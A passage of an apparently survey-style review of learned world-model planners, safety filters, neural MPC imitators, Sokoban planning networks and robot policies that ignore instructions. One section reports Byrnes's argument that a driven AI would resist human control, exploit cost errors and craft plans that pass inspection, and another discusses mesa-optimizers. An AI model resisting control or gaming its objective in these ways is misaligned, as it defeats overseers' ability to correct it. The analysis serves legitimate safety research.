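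In simulation, Zholus and colleagues also put a kitchen appliance between the arm and its goal. With the smaller models, the arm got stuck on the near side, much like the delivery robot at its wall. Larger models got the arm around the appliance when they were trained to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. The score measured progress towards the goal, so it would not have shown whether the arm hit the appliance.

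S-JEPA, described in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), scores each plan by estimating how likely the goal is to follow from it, rather than by the usual distance between the predicted outcome and the goal. If a push might send a cup to the left or to the right, an ordinary predictor returns something like the average of the two, which matches neither outcome. In a test with uncertain outcomes, S-JEPA reached the goal 86% of the time, compared with 38% for a planner using the distance. On a real robot arm, it completed 85 of 100 trials, compared with 60 for the distance-based planner.

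If a goal is further away than S-JEPA's predictor has learned to look ahead, the score ranks the correct actions no better than chance. The planner still returns an action and does not report that the goal is out of range, so an operator could easily miss this limit.

Success rates can be higher in simulation. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 98% on the block-pushing task and 87% on a task with cubes. But all three planners in the table constrain only the robot's own movements, not what happens to the scene.

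### Constraints on a learned model

Engineers who can put a firm bound on a model's errors can use the tube method from robust MPC. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) shows how to do this for a learned linear model. If the true system differs from the learned one by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, its next state is

$$x_{k+1} = \hat{A}x_k + \hat{B}u_k + \tilde{w}_k, \qquad \tilde{w}_k = \Delta_A x_k + \Delta_B u_k + w_k.$$

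The controller treats $\tilde{w}_k$ as one large disturbance. In the earlier example, where $x$ can move by at most 1 per step, suppose the model misjudges the effect of a command by up to 10% and outside disturbances add at most another 0.1. The combined disturbance is at most 0.2, so the central path again has to stay between 0.4 and 9.6. The proof then holds for the learned model too, provided that 10% is the largest possible error.

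A safety filter separates the constraints from the pursuit of the goal. Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced one widely used version, the predictive safety filter, in 2018. Any planner or policy proposes a command $u_{\text{prop}}$, and the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2$$

subject to the constraints at every step and to the condition that the plan ends in a known safe set. If a safe continuation exists after the proposed command, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest command that has one. The goal appears nowhere in this problem, so the same filter works for every goal. The filter still needs a model, however, and *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) points out that the robust version requires engineers to know the size and character of the uncertainty in advance.

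Nobody has such a bound for a robot that plans from camera images, and one response is to learn the filter as well. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier to recognize failures in a world model's summaries, then uses the world model to work out which situations lead to failure and how to steer away from them. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify which failure to avoid by giving the robot an image while it is running, so the constraint is as easy to change as the goal.

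Both methods assume that the world model predicts failures correctly. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a counterexample in which the training data never showed the robot entering a certain dangerous area. When the robot was about to enter it, the world model predicted that the robot would suddenly appear in a safe place, so a filter relying on that prediction would not have intervened.

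Other methods replace the firm bound with a statistical one. In *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026), simulated vehicles parked using camera images. They had to avoid obstacles and stay within the parking area, and those with a trailer also had to avoid jackknifing. Kim and colleagues added one network that converts the world model's predictions into physical movement and another that marks unsafe areas in the current image, so they could write the constraints in physical terms.

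They then measured the prediction errors on recorded drives kept out of training. For each drive they noted the largest error, scaled so that different kinds of error were comparable. With 99 such drives and a desired reliability of 90%, the method takes the 90th smallest of these errors and draws a band of that width around every predicted path. If the next drive is statistically like the recorded ones, the vehicle has at least a 90% chance of staying within the band. The planner keeps part of a plan only if the whole band obeys the constraints and the vehicle can then stop safely.

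The vehicles broke no constraint in 288 trials, and they parked successfully in 82% to 99% of trials, depending on the task. With the shield off, vehicles with trailers broke a constraint in 34% of trials, and their parking success rate was 60%, compared with 82% when it was on. These results are the best evidence so far that a planner with a learned world model can obey constraints. However, if the true violation rate were 1%, 288 independent trials would still produce no violations about one time in 18.

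The optimizer's curse weakens the guarantee. A planner picks the plans that look best rather than a random sample of the recorded drives, and the errors in those plans may be unusually large. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover all candidate plans at once, and applies to the chosen plan only if that plan resembles the recorded drives. It also assumes that obstacles stay still, and covers only a plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning.

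Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust their filter during operation based on its errors so far. They prove that, in the long run, the rate at which the filter's uncertainty estimates are wrong stays below a user-chosen level. They call this a soft guarantee, since a single wrong estimate could still cause an accident.

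The planner in Younger (2026), *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, builds a learned safety constraint into its search and imposes it at every step. Sampling-based planners usually discard or penalize unsafe candidates instead, so the constraint doesn't guide them towards safe ones. Younger's planner also reports whether its plan satisfies the constraint or whether it found no acceptable plan nearby, which the other planners in this section don't do.

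In two simulated navigation tasks, Younger's planner had fewer safety violations than sampling planners with 128 times as many candidates, but the difference was not statistically significant. The planner enforces safety in the learned model, which can be wrong about the world. The goal moved each time the robot reached it, and the planner followed it without retraining. But the planner had learned its reward from data too, so a different kind of task would have needed new training.

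### LeCun's guardrails and Byrnes's objection

Yann LeCun proposed JEPAs in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, as part of a design for much more capable AI. The agent in this design searches for actions whose predicted results have a low cost. Part of that cost is fixed, so training can't alter it. A learned critic estimates costs further in the future, and a module called the configurator adapts the cost to the current task.

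LeCun now calls this approach objective-driven AI. In August 2025 he summarized it as building systems that can only take actions that serve the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. His guardrails included submission to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not running people over. He argues that this makes AI steerable and safe, unlike language models, which he considers uncontrollable.

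The word "guardrail" could mean either a penalty or a constraint. The 2022 paper describes guardrails as terms in the cost, which would make them penalties that other gains can outweigh, but the phrase "subject to guardrails" suggests constraints.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that LeCun had left out the hardest part, what to put into the fixed cost. LeCun had suggested hunger, pain and curiosity in his paper. Byrnes replied that an AI with such drives would have reason to resist people's control, and that removing the drives wouldn't help, because even the wish to design a better solar cell would give it reason to resist.

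LeCun's paper had only a few phrases about costs that would make an AI kind, so Byrnes worked out one possible version. People rate video clips for how well the humans in them are doing, a network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers install that network as part of the fixed cost. An AI might then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. The network would have to score situations unlike any that people had rated, while the planner searched for the situations that scored best. If the network or the critic mistakenly gave some strange plan a very good score, the planner would favor that plan.

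Several people replied. One suggested computing the cost from the world model's internal variables instead of raw video, which might make it harder to fool. But those variables change as the world model learns, and the cost is supposed to stay fixed. Another proposed training the network on huge amounts of video to predict how a typical person would feel. Byrnes answered that he had already assumed good training methods and that the difficulty lay elsewhere.

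A more promising reply is that people can inspect an explicit plan and reject it if it leads to a catastrophe. Zholus and colleagues have built a network that could help with this by turning RoboJEPA's predictions back into video, though they use it only for illustration. But the video would contain the world model's mistakes, and a capable enough system might learn to produce plans that pass inspection.

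LeCun answers that engineers will make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they did with jet engines, and that worrying about superhuman AI now is like worrying about jet safety in 1920. Byrnes thinks anyone designing something like a new intelligent species should first find out how to make it care about people.

The experiments support LeCun's view of steerability, at least for short tasks with objects on a table. People gave the robots new goals, and the robots often achieved them without retraining. The parking trials also show that a guardrail can work when engineers can define it using distances and angles. None of the experiments tested a guardrail like empathy, for which nobody has a comparable definition.

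The evidence favours Byrnes on the exploitation of errors. Agrawal and colleagues saw a planner exploit errors in a learned model even in a simple maze. Sampling and adversarial training greatly reduced the problem, but those were errors of prediction, which a simulator could reveal. If the cost function is wrong, running the plan doesn't expose the mistake unless people notice that the result is bad. The experiments don't show whether such systems would resist control, because none gave the robot a way to affect whether people could stop it.

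## Experiments in which the planning itself is learned

The robot planners with learned world models still search for actions while the robot runs, so a new goal can take effect at the next step. But a cheap chip may not finish an MPC optimization before the next command is due, so engineers have trained networks to imitate the controller and output its commands directly. Researchers have also found networks that learned to plan without a planner to imitate, because planning helped them solve puzzles. In both cases the planning takes place inside a trained network, where an operator can't easily change the goal.

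### Computing the commands in advance

Explicit MPC avoids the search without any learning. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad and colleagues, 2002) gave an algorithm that computes the best command for every state before the controller starts running. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the states divide into regions, each with its own linear formula for the command. The running controller only has to find the region that contains the current state and evaluate its formula. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) had already reported that such a controller keeps the stability properties of ordinary MPC.

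Suppose that a number $x$ can move by at most 1 per step, as in the earlier example, and that the controller plans only one step ahead. It minimizes

$$(x+u-r)^2 + \rho\,u^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |u| \le 1,$$

where $r$ is the target and $\rho$ sets the cost of movement. The best command is $(r-x)/(1+\rho)$, cut off at 1 and −1. With a target of 9 and $\rho = 1$, the controller moves by 1 whenever $x$ is below 7 and by $(9-x)/2$ from there on.

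Engineers can leave the target adjustable because the command is also piecewise linear in $r$, and one set of regions can cover every combination of $x$ and $r$. They can't do this for $\rho$, because it is in the denominator. If $\rho$ rises to 3, the formula becomes $(9-x)/4$ and the boundary between the regions shifts from 7 to 5, so engineers have to recompute the regions. Recomputing them is trivial here, but Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, note that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. The method is therefore practical only for small problems.

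### Imitating the controller with a network

To train an imitator, engineers solve the MPC problem for a large number of states and record the command each time. A network then learns to produce the same commands from the same states. The cost function determines the commands in the training examples, but the finished network has no separate cost function that someone could read or edit. Changing the cost therefore usually requires new examples and new training. Hose, Brunzema and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* that computing the examples can take tens of thousands of processor-core hours, and that engineers have to repeat the computation whenever they change the model, the cost or the constraints. They think this is one reason imitators are rare on fast-moving robots.

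Designers can keep a setting adjustable by making it an input to the network. The network in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019), which imitates MPC for a robot arm, receives the target along with the arm's state. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025), which applies MPC to type 1 diabetes, also uses settings in the cost function and the constraints as inputs. But designers have to decide in advance which settings people may want to change, and the training examples have to cover them.

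A network that imitates MPC also loses the guarantees that came with the optimization. MPC often operates at the limit of a constraint, so a slightly wrong command can violate it. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) recover a guarantee by first designing an MPC controller that tolerates small errors in its own commands, much as a tube controller tolerates disturbances. If the network's commands never differ from this controller's by more than the tolerated error, the proofs for the controller, including recursive feasibility, also apply to the network.

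They tried this on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration. The controller set a coolant flow between 0 and 2 and could tolerate errors of up to 0.0051. They trained a small network on 1.6 million examples, ran it from random starting states and compared its command with the MPC controller's at every step. A run counted as a success only if the error stayed within the limit throughout. The network succeeded in 99.87% of 34,980 runs. They concluded, with 99% confidence, that it would keep the reactor stable and within its constraints at least 99% of the time. The procedure took about 500 hours on a PC. The network then needed 3 milliseconds to compute a command, compared with 0.7 seconds for the optimization.

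### How many trials a guarantee needs

The confidence figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. In $n$ independent trials, the chance that the measured success rate is too high by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Suppose engineers want to be 99.9% confident that the true success rate is at most one percentage point below the measured one. They need

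$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 1000}{2 \times 0.01^2} \;\approx\; 34{,}500 \text{ trials.}$$

A margin of half a point would take four times as many trials, or about 138,000. Hertneck and colleagues used a version of the inequality that covers errors in both directions, which would need about 38,000 trials for the one-point margin. That many trials can be run in simulation but hardly on a real robot, so the guarantee usually depends on the accuracy of a simulator.

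The result holds only for the cost function and conditions in the trials. If engineers train a network for a new cost function, they have to test it from the beginning. If the target is an input, the trials have to include many targets, and the guarantee then covers the average over them. Suppose one target in 200 always fails and the others always work. The measured success rate will be about 99.5%, but an operator who enters the bad target will see a failure every time. The robot-arm test also kept the target fixed during each trial, so it didn't cover target changes during a movement.

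High confidence can be hard to reach in practice. The 2023 review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* describes a 2020 project that struggled to pass the test at high probability levels, although its controller worked well and ran 200 times faster than the original.

Alsmeier and colleagues replace the trials with a condition on the training data. If a state is at distance $d$ from a training example, and the MPC command varies smoothly between the two, the network's error at that state is at most

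$$(L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}})\,d + \varepsilon_D.$$

Here $\varepsilon_D$ is the largest error on the examples, and the two $L$ values limit how quickly the MPC command and the network's command can change between states. If the examples are close enough together, the robust controller can tolerate the error at every state the examples cover, not just in 99% of runs.

This takes a great many examples. For a reactor with four state variables, Alsmeier and colleagues started with a grid of 21 values per variable, or 194,481 points. The same grid for a quadcopter with ten state variables would have about 17 trillion points, and an adjustable target would add at least one more variable. The proof also needs correct values for $L_{\text{MPC}}$ and $L_{\text{NN}}$. In the reactor example, they estimated $L_{\text{MPC}}$ from 10,000 sampled points, a sample that could miss a place where the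 command changes faster.

### Keeping the old plan as a fallback

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, check the network's output while the system runs. Their network proposes a series of commands, as MPC does, and the software simulates that series in the model. The controller adopts the new series if it obeys the constraints, ends in the terminal set and does no worse on the MPC objective than the old plan shifted by one step. Otherwise it keeps the shifted plan. The system stays within its constraints however bad the network is, provided that the model is accurate and the controller starts with an allowed plan.

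They tested this on a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid a wall. The network alone satisfied the constraints in 84.8% of runs. Adding the check raised this to 100%, with the controller using the old plan at about 8% of steps. Running the network and checking its plan took about 0.2 milliseconds, thousands of times less than the full optimization. In a simulated reactor, the network alone was safe in 99.9% of runs, but the controller still used the old plan at nearly half of the steps, almost always because it scored better on the control objective.

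This method discards a faulty plan without trying to repair it. Finding an efficient way to make such plans exactly feasible for nonlinear systems is one of the open questions listed in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026).

The fallback protects the constraints but doesn't make the goal easier to change. If an operator enters a new target in the checking software but doesn't change the network, the network still proposes plans that lead to the old target, and the stored plan leads there too. The system may stay within its limits but never go to the new target. A new constraint is easier to add, because the check can reject plans that break it and the network doesn't need retraining. But the stored plan may also break the new constraint, which would leave the controller without a safe fallback.

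### Adjusting an imitator without retraining

Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe (2024), in *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC*, made an imitator partly adjustable. They trained a second network to predict how the MPC command would change if someone changed a setting slightly. If $\theta$ stands for the current settings and $\theta_{\text{nom}}$ for those used in training, the controller's command is

$$u = \pi(x) + D(x)\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{nom}}),$$

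where $\pi(x)$ is the first network's command and $D(x)$ is the second network's estimate of how fast the command changes with each setting.

The one-step controller shows how far such a correction can reach. With $x = 8$, a target of 9 and $\rho = 1$, the best command is 0.5, and it falls at a rate of 0.25 per unit of $\rho$. Even if both networks are perfect, the correction is accurate only for small changes:

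| New value of $\rho$ | Best command | Corrected imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.17 | −0.5 |

At $\rho = 3$ the imitator stops short of the target, and at $\rho = 5$ it moves away from it. The correction can also fail where a limit determines the command. At $x = 6.5$ the controller moves by the maximum of 1 even if $\rho$ changes slightly, so the estimated rate is zero. If $\rho$ rises to 3, the best command drops to about 0.63, but the imitator still moves by 1. Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe prove stability only for small enough changes, and they assume that the same constraints remain active.

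They tested the method on a cart that has to swing a pole upright and balance it. Computing the examples took more than 12,000 core hours. Without corrections, the imitator failed on two real carts whose masses and friction differed from the values used in training. When the team entered values identified from each cart's own movements, the same networks, running on a chip that costs a few dollars, succeeded on both carts. Tuning took minutes, whereas recomputing the examples would have taken weeks. The formula also allows changes to the cost function, but the experiments changed only physical properties. They therefore show that people can correct an imitator's model without retraining it, but not how well people could change its goal.

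In the 2025 follow-up, Hose and colleagues had a program choose the masses, friction and similar values, using about 20 trials on the machine. The program maximizes a separate score, such as how long the pole stays up, which doesn't have to match the cost function in the original MPC problem. Engineers can therefore shift the behaviour towards a somewhat different objective, but only as far as corrections to the original commands allow.

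### Networks that learned to plan

In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a type of network called DRC to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a search program, but it played as though it were planning. For instance, it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to process the opening position.

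Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside such a network. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). For each square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. A probe might predict the moves by working them out from the board itself, so Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the board alone. These did far worse, which suggests that the plan was already in the activations. The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they improved when the network had to wait before its first move.

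*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a similar precaution when reading a language model's planned route through a grid. Its decoder produces all the moves at once, because producing them one by one would let it predict later moves from earlier ones.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network that plays Sokoban makes its plans. The network stores its working memory in 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In a "box moves right" channel, a high number on a square means the player will push a box right from there. Fixed weights extend each path one square at a time. Walls contribute negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase dead ends. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers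 erased the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths, the share of puzzles solved fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by about 11%. They could not interpret 21 of the channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found a small difference between what the network was trained for and what it computes. The training reward slightly penalized every step, but the path channels do not represent the length of a path. The network usually takes the shorter route because shorter paths connect to their target first. They consider the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from its training goal. The difference is harmless here, but finding it took a detailed study of a small network, whereas an engineer could notice a missing penalty in an MPC controller by reading one formula.

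### Redirecting a network by editing it

Both teams edited the activations to test whether they had found the real plan. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and added the direction of the long route at the long route's first square, then counted how often the network solved the level by the long route. Taufeeque and colleagues counted how often an edit changed the next move to one they had chosen.

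| Study | What they edited | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | The player's route | 90–99% of levels | Random edits: 28–34% |
| Bush and colleagues | A box's route | 56–81% of levels | Random edits: 4–32% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Box path channels | 86% of moves | Probes: 83% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Player path channels | 53% of moves | Probes: 21% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Channels for the next move only | 99–99.7% of moves | None |

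The most reliable edits were to the channels that hold only the next move. Someone who edits those has to choose each move, so they are more or less playing the game by hand. The figure for the player's path channels is low partly because of the test, since these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. The figures cover 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting only 25. Bush and colleagues also had to repeat the "never" edits at every step.

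These edits changed the network's route but not its goal. It still pushed every box onto a target. The network receives the board as input, including the targets, so people can already change where the boxes should go by moving a target. But they can't use the input to specify a goal such as "leave this box in the corner", and neither team tried to give the network such a goal through edits. With a classical planner, a user can write that goal as a single line in the problem file, and a sound planner returns only plans that achieve it.

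Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closer to editing a goal. They studied a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. Some of the network's channels tracked the cheese's position, and editing them gave the researchers partial control over where the network went. But training had not distinguished "go to the cheese" from "go to the top right", and the network sometimes headed for the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, a tendency that editing the cheese channels does not remove.

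Designers can make a network easier to redirect by building in a separate representation of its plan. The robot policy in *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) represents its plan separately from the part that produces movements. Steering the plan worked better than steering the movements in 38 of 40 layouts that the policy had not trained on. Editing has been less effective in language models, which have no such built-in representation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes edits to models' internal representations of their opponents. In simple repeated games, the edits moved the models' strategies in the intended direction in about 70% of trials, but in The Chameleon, a game about a secret word, they did no better than chance.

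Changing a planner's goal file also takes care, as the Remote Agent's engineers found when a shorter scenario made their planner run out of time. But they knew which lines to change and what each one meant. Before editing a network, researchers have to find the relevant channels and work out what they do, then repeat this for each newly trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues partly automated the labelling and found similar mechanisms in four other networks, all with the same architecture and trained on Sokoban.

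## Experiments on whether trained policies follow the goal they are given

A goal-conditioned policy takes its goal as an input, so users can redirect it without editing it. An MPC controller responds to its target because engineers wrote the target into the cost function. A trained policy instead learns from examples how much the goal should affect its actions, and it may learn to make little use of the goal or ignore it.

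### How the goal enters training

The universal value functions that Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015 can be trained by trial and error, but learning is slow if a robot gets a reward only when it reaches its goal. A robot that sets out for room A and ends up in room C gets no reward, so it learns very little from the attempt.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) introduced a way to learn more from failed attempts to reach a goal. Suppose a program is given room A as its goal but ends up in room C. It stores the trip twice, once as a failure to reach room A and once with the goal relabelled as room C, which makes it a success. The network learns from the second copy how to reach room C. After many relabelled failures, it can reach a range of places, and eventually room A.

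Robots that take typed instructions usually learn by imitation. People operate a robot by remote control and label each recording with an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate". The network learns to reproduce the recorded movement $a$ from the camera image $s$ and the instruction $g$. In a simple version, training minimizes the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\lVert \pi(s,g) - a \rVert^2\big].$$

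Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The recordings pair each instruction with a correct movement and never show which movements would have been wrong. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the recordings also never show a robot holding still because it has no task.

### Why training can leave the goal unused

Suppose the scene alone reveals the task in a fraction $q$ of the training cases. For example, the robot may always have picked up the soup when the soup stood at the front of the table. In the remaining cases, $k$ different tasks are equally common in the same scene. A policy that ignores the instruction can still act correctly in all the revealing scenes and in one out of $k$ of the others, so its success rate on the training tasks can reach

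$$q + \frac{1-q}{k}.$$

With $q = 0.95$ and $k = 10$, this is 95.5%. At $q = 1$ it is 100%, so a policy that follows its instructions and one that ignores them produce the same movement in every training case. They therefore have the same error, and neither training nor a test on the same pairs of scenes and instructions can distinguish them.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this limit in terms of information:

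$$I(g; a \mid s) \le H(g \mid s).$$

The left side measures how much the instruction and the movement reveal about each other once the scene is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is once the scene is known. If the scene always reveals the task, both sides are zero, and the instruction cannot improve the network's predictions.

Lian and colleagues tested this by training a VLA without instructions on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks with four suites of ten tasks each. In three suites each scene has only one task, while all ten tasks in the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, share one scene. That makes $q = 0.75$ and $k = 10$, so by the formula a policy without instructions can succeed at most 77.5% of the time overall and 10% in LIBERO-Goal. The policy reached 71% overall and 9.8% in LIBERO-Goal, compared with 97% and 97.4% with instructions. On 24 tasks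 from RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, success was 44.6% without instructions and 47.8% with them. A good score on tasks that can be inferred from the scene is therefore very little evidence that a robot follows instructions.

Large collections of robot data have a similar weakness. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that these collections consist of many separate datasets, each with few tasks and its own surroundings, so a policy can identify the task from the background. They trained one policy on instruction C with the camera at position A and on instruction D with the camera at position B. When they gave the real robot instruction D with the camera at position A, it carried out instruction C.

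The argument shows only that a policy can ignore its goal. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, painted a colored square in the corner of every training image for LIBERO-Goal, with a different color for each task. The image therefore always revealed the task, so $q$ was 1. When the square and the instruction later disagreed, the policy still carried out the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the network's ability to process language before this training, which let it fit the data using the instructions before it had learned anything about the squares. When either of two cues is enough to identify the task, a policy tends to rely on the one its network can use sooner. In ordinary robot data, the rival cue is often the arrangement of the objects, which vision networks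 already represent well.

### Changing the instruction in a familiar scene

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed instructions to name a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models mostly went on picking up the original object. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed a robot making nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx" as when it was "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". Given a proper instruction, a robot also reached for the dressing's usual place after the researchers had removed the bottle. The paper gives examples of these failures but no rates.

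Later experiments measured how often a policy carried out the new instruction and how often it did the original task. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed which object the policy was told to pick up, in simulation and on real robots. In the table, OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 are VLAs.

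| Scenes | Experiment | Policy | Did the new task | Did the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal: ten tasks share a scene | Jang and colleagues | GR00T N1.7 | 96% | 0% |
| LIBERO-Object: the layout reveals the task | Jiang and colleagues | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 91% |
| LIBERO-Object | Jiang and colleagues | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 12% | 70% |
| LIBERO-Object | Xie and Alanwar | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 28% | 30% |
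| LIBERO-Object | Xie and Alanwar | OpenVLA-OFT | 0–1% | 97–100% |
| 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes | Fang and colleagues | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13% | 61% |
| Six real scenes | Jiang and colleagues | GR00T N1.7 | 3% | 91% |

The difference between LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Object fits the argument about $q$, and it appears even within a single network. Xie and Alanwar also trained one OpenVLA-OFT policy on all four suites, and it carried out the changed instruction in 98% of trials in LIBERO-Goal and in none in LIBERO-Object. The two results for $\pi_{0.5}$ in LIBERO-Object differ a good deal, so neither precisely measures how often that model follows a changed instruction.

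Even the 96% in LIBERO-Goal is for instructions that the policy had been trained on in that scene. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, wrote 59 further tasks for LIBERO scenes, most of which recombine familiar objects and places. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 94% of attempts at the original tasks and 21% of attempts at the new ones. When they changed only the destination, for example from the plate to the stove, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed in all 260 attempts. A policy can therefore reliably follow familiar goals and still fail when a user combines their parts in a new way.

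The policies do encode the new instruction. Jiang and colleagues trained probes that read the newly named object from a network's activations with high accuracy, even though the robot usually reached for the old one. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction or the scene for $\pi_{0.5}$ in 381 trials and labelled what the robot did. It repeated the original task in 52% of them, did another task from its training in 15%, and fully or nearly met the changed requirement in 27%. Chen and colleagues compare the instruction to a key that retrieves a familiar movement, which the robot then adjusts using its camera.

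An operator may also want to correct how a robot is doing a task, for example where it grips an object or which path it takes. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reports that VLAs don't reliably follow such instructions and that frequent interventions during a task considerably reduced success.

### Impossible and empty instructions

Jang and colleagues tested whether a robot stays still when it has no task it can do. They ran six trained policies in the kitchen scene from LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks are possible. Each policy ran from the same 200 starting arrangements with the same random seeds, and only the instruction changed.

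With an empty instruction, the robot started moving in all 1,200 trials. Five of the six policies completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of their trials, and each completed certain tasks most often, such as putting the bowl on the plate. The instructions "Do something" and "xxx" had much the same effect. If an operator clears the instruction box to stop such a robot, it may therefore start a task no one requested, so it still needs an external safeguard that can stop it.

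Jang and colleagues also gave two versions of GR00T N1.7 impossible instructions, including "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The robot didn't hold still in any of the 400 trials, and it completed an unrelated task in 61% of them with one version and 73% with the other. When the changed instruction was possible, the same versions carried it out in 92% and 96% of trials, so the instruction determined which task the robot did, but an impossible one didn't stop it from acting.

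Ordinary scoring can hide this behaviour. LIBERO assigns one task to each starting arrangement and normally counts only that task. By this measure, one GR00T version succeeded in 6.5% of trials with an empty instruction, which makes it look almost inactive, but it completed one of the ten tasks in 63% of the same trials.

Jang and colleagues then tried three remedies. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction never kept a robot still, and it cut one policy's success on ordinary tasks from 75.5% to 1%. A more successful remedy held the robot still if the policy's first movements were nearly the same as those it would make for an empty instruction. This worked for five of the six policies, but with $\pi_{0.5}$ it blocked 22% of ordinary instructions.

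The remaining remedy was to train the policies further to hold still when given empty or meaningless text. In 1,800 trials with such text, the robot completed no task, although its arm often drifted. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the robot still did some other task in 66% to 70% of trials. The extra training had taught the policies to recognize text that doesn't look like an instruction, but not to judge whether a task is possible.

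### Attempts at repair

A policy can ignore its goal when the scene reveals the task, so an obvious fix is to record several tasks in each scene, which lowers $q$. Hou and Zhao tried this with $\pi_{0.5}$. Training on one new task raised success on that task from 4% to 90%, but they acknowledge that the policy may have memorized another movement. With five new tasks, success rose from 0% to 28%, but only to 4% when the training also included LIBERO's 40 original tasks. With 16 new tasks and no original ones, it fell from 26% to 6%. They tested each task only five or ten times. They also adjusted only a small part of the network, on a single graphics card, so larger training runs might do better.

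Researchers can also use recordings to create contrasting examples that nobody demonstrated. *CAST* (2025) adds counterfactual labels, which describe other things the robot could have done at the same point. In scenes with distracting objects, a policy trained with these labels succeeded twice as often as one trained on ordinary labels. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) pairs recorded movements with the wrong instructions, trains a second network to recognize the mismatch, and uses that network's score as a reward for training the policy. The policy's success rate on changed tasks in LIBERO-Goal was 46%, compared with 17% for $\pi_{0.5}$.

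Fang and colleagues strengthen the effect of the instruction while the robot runs. Their program computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}), \qquad \omega > 1.$$

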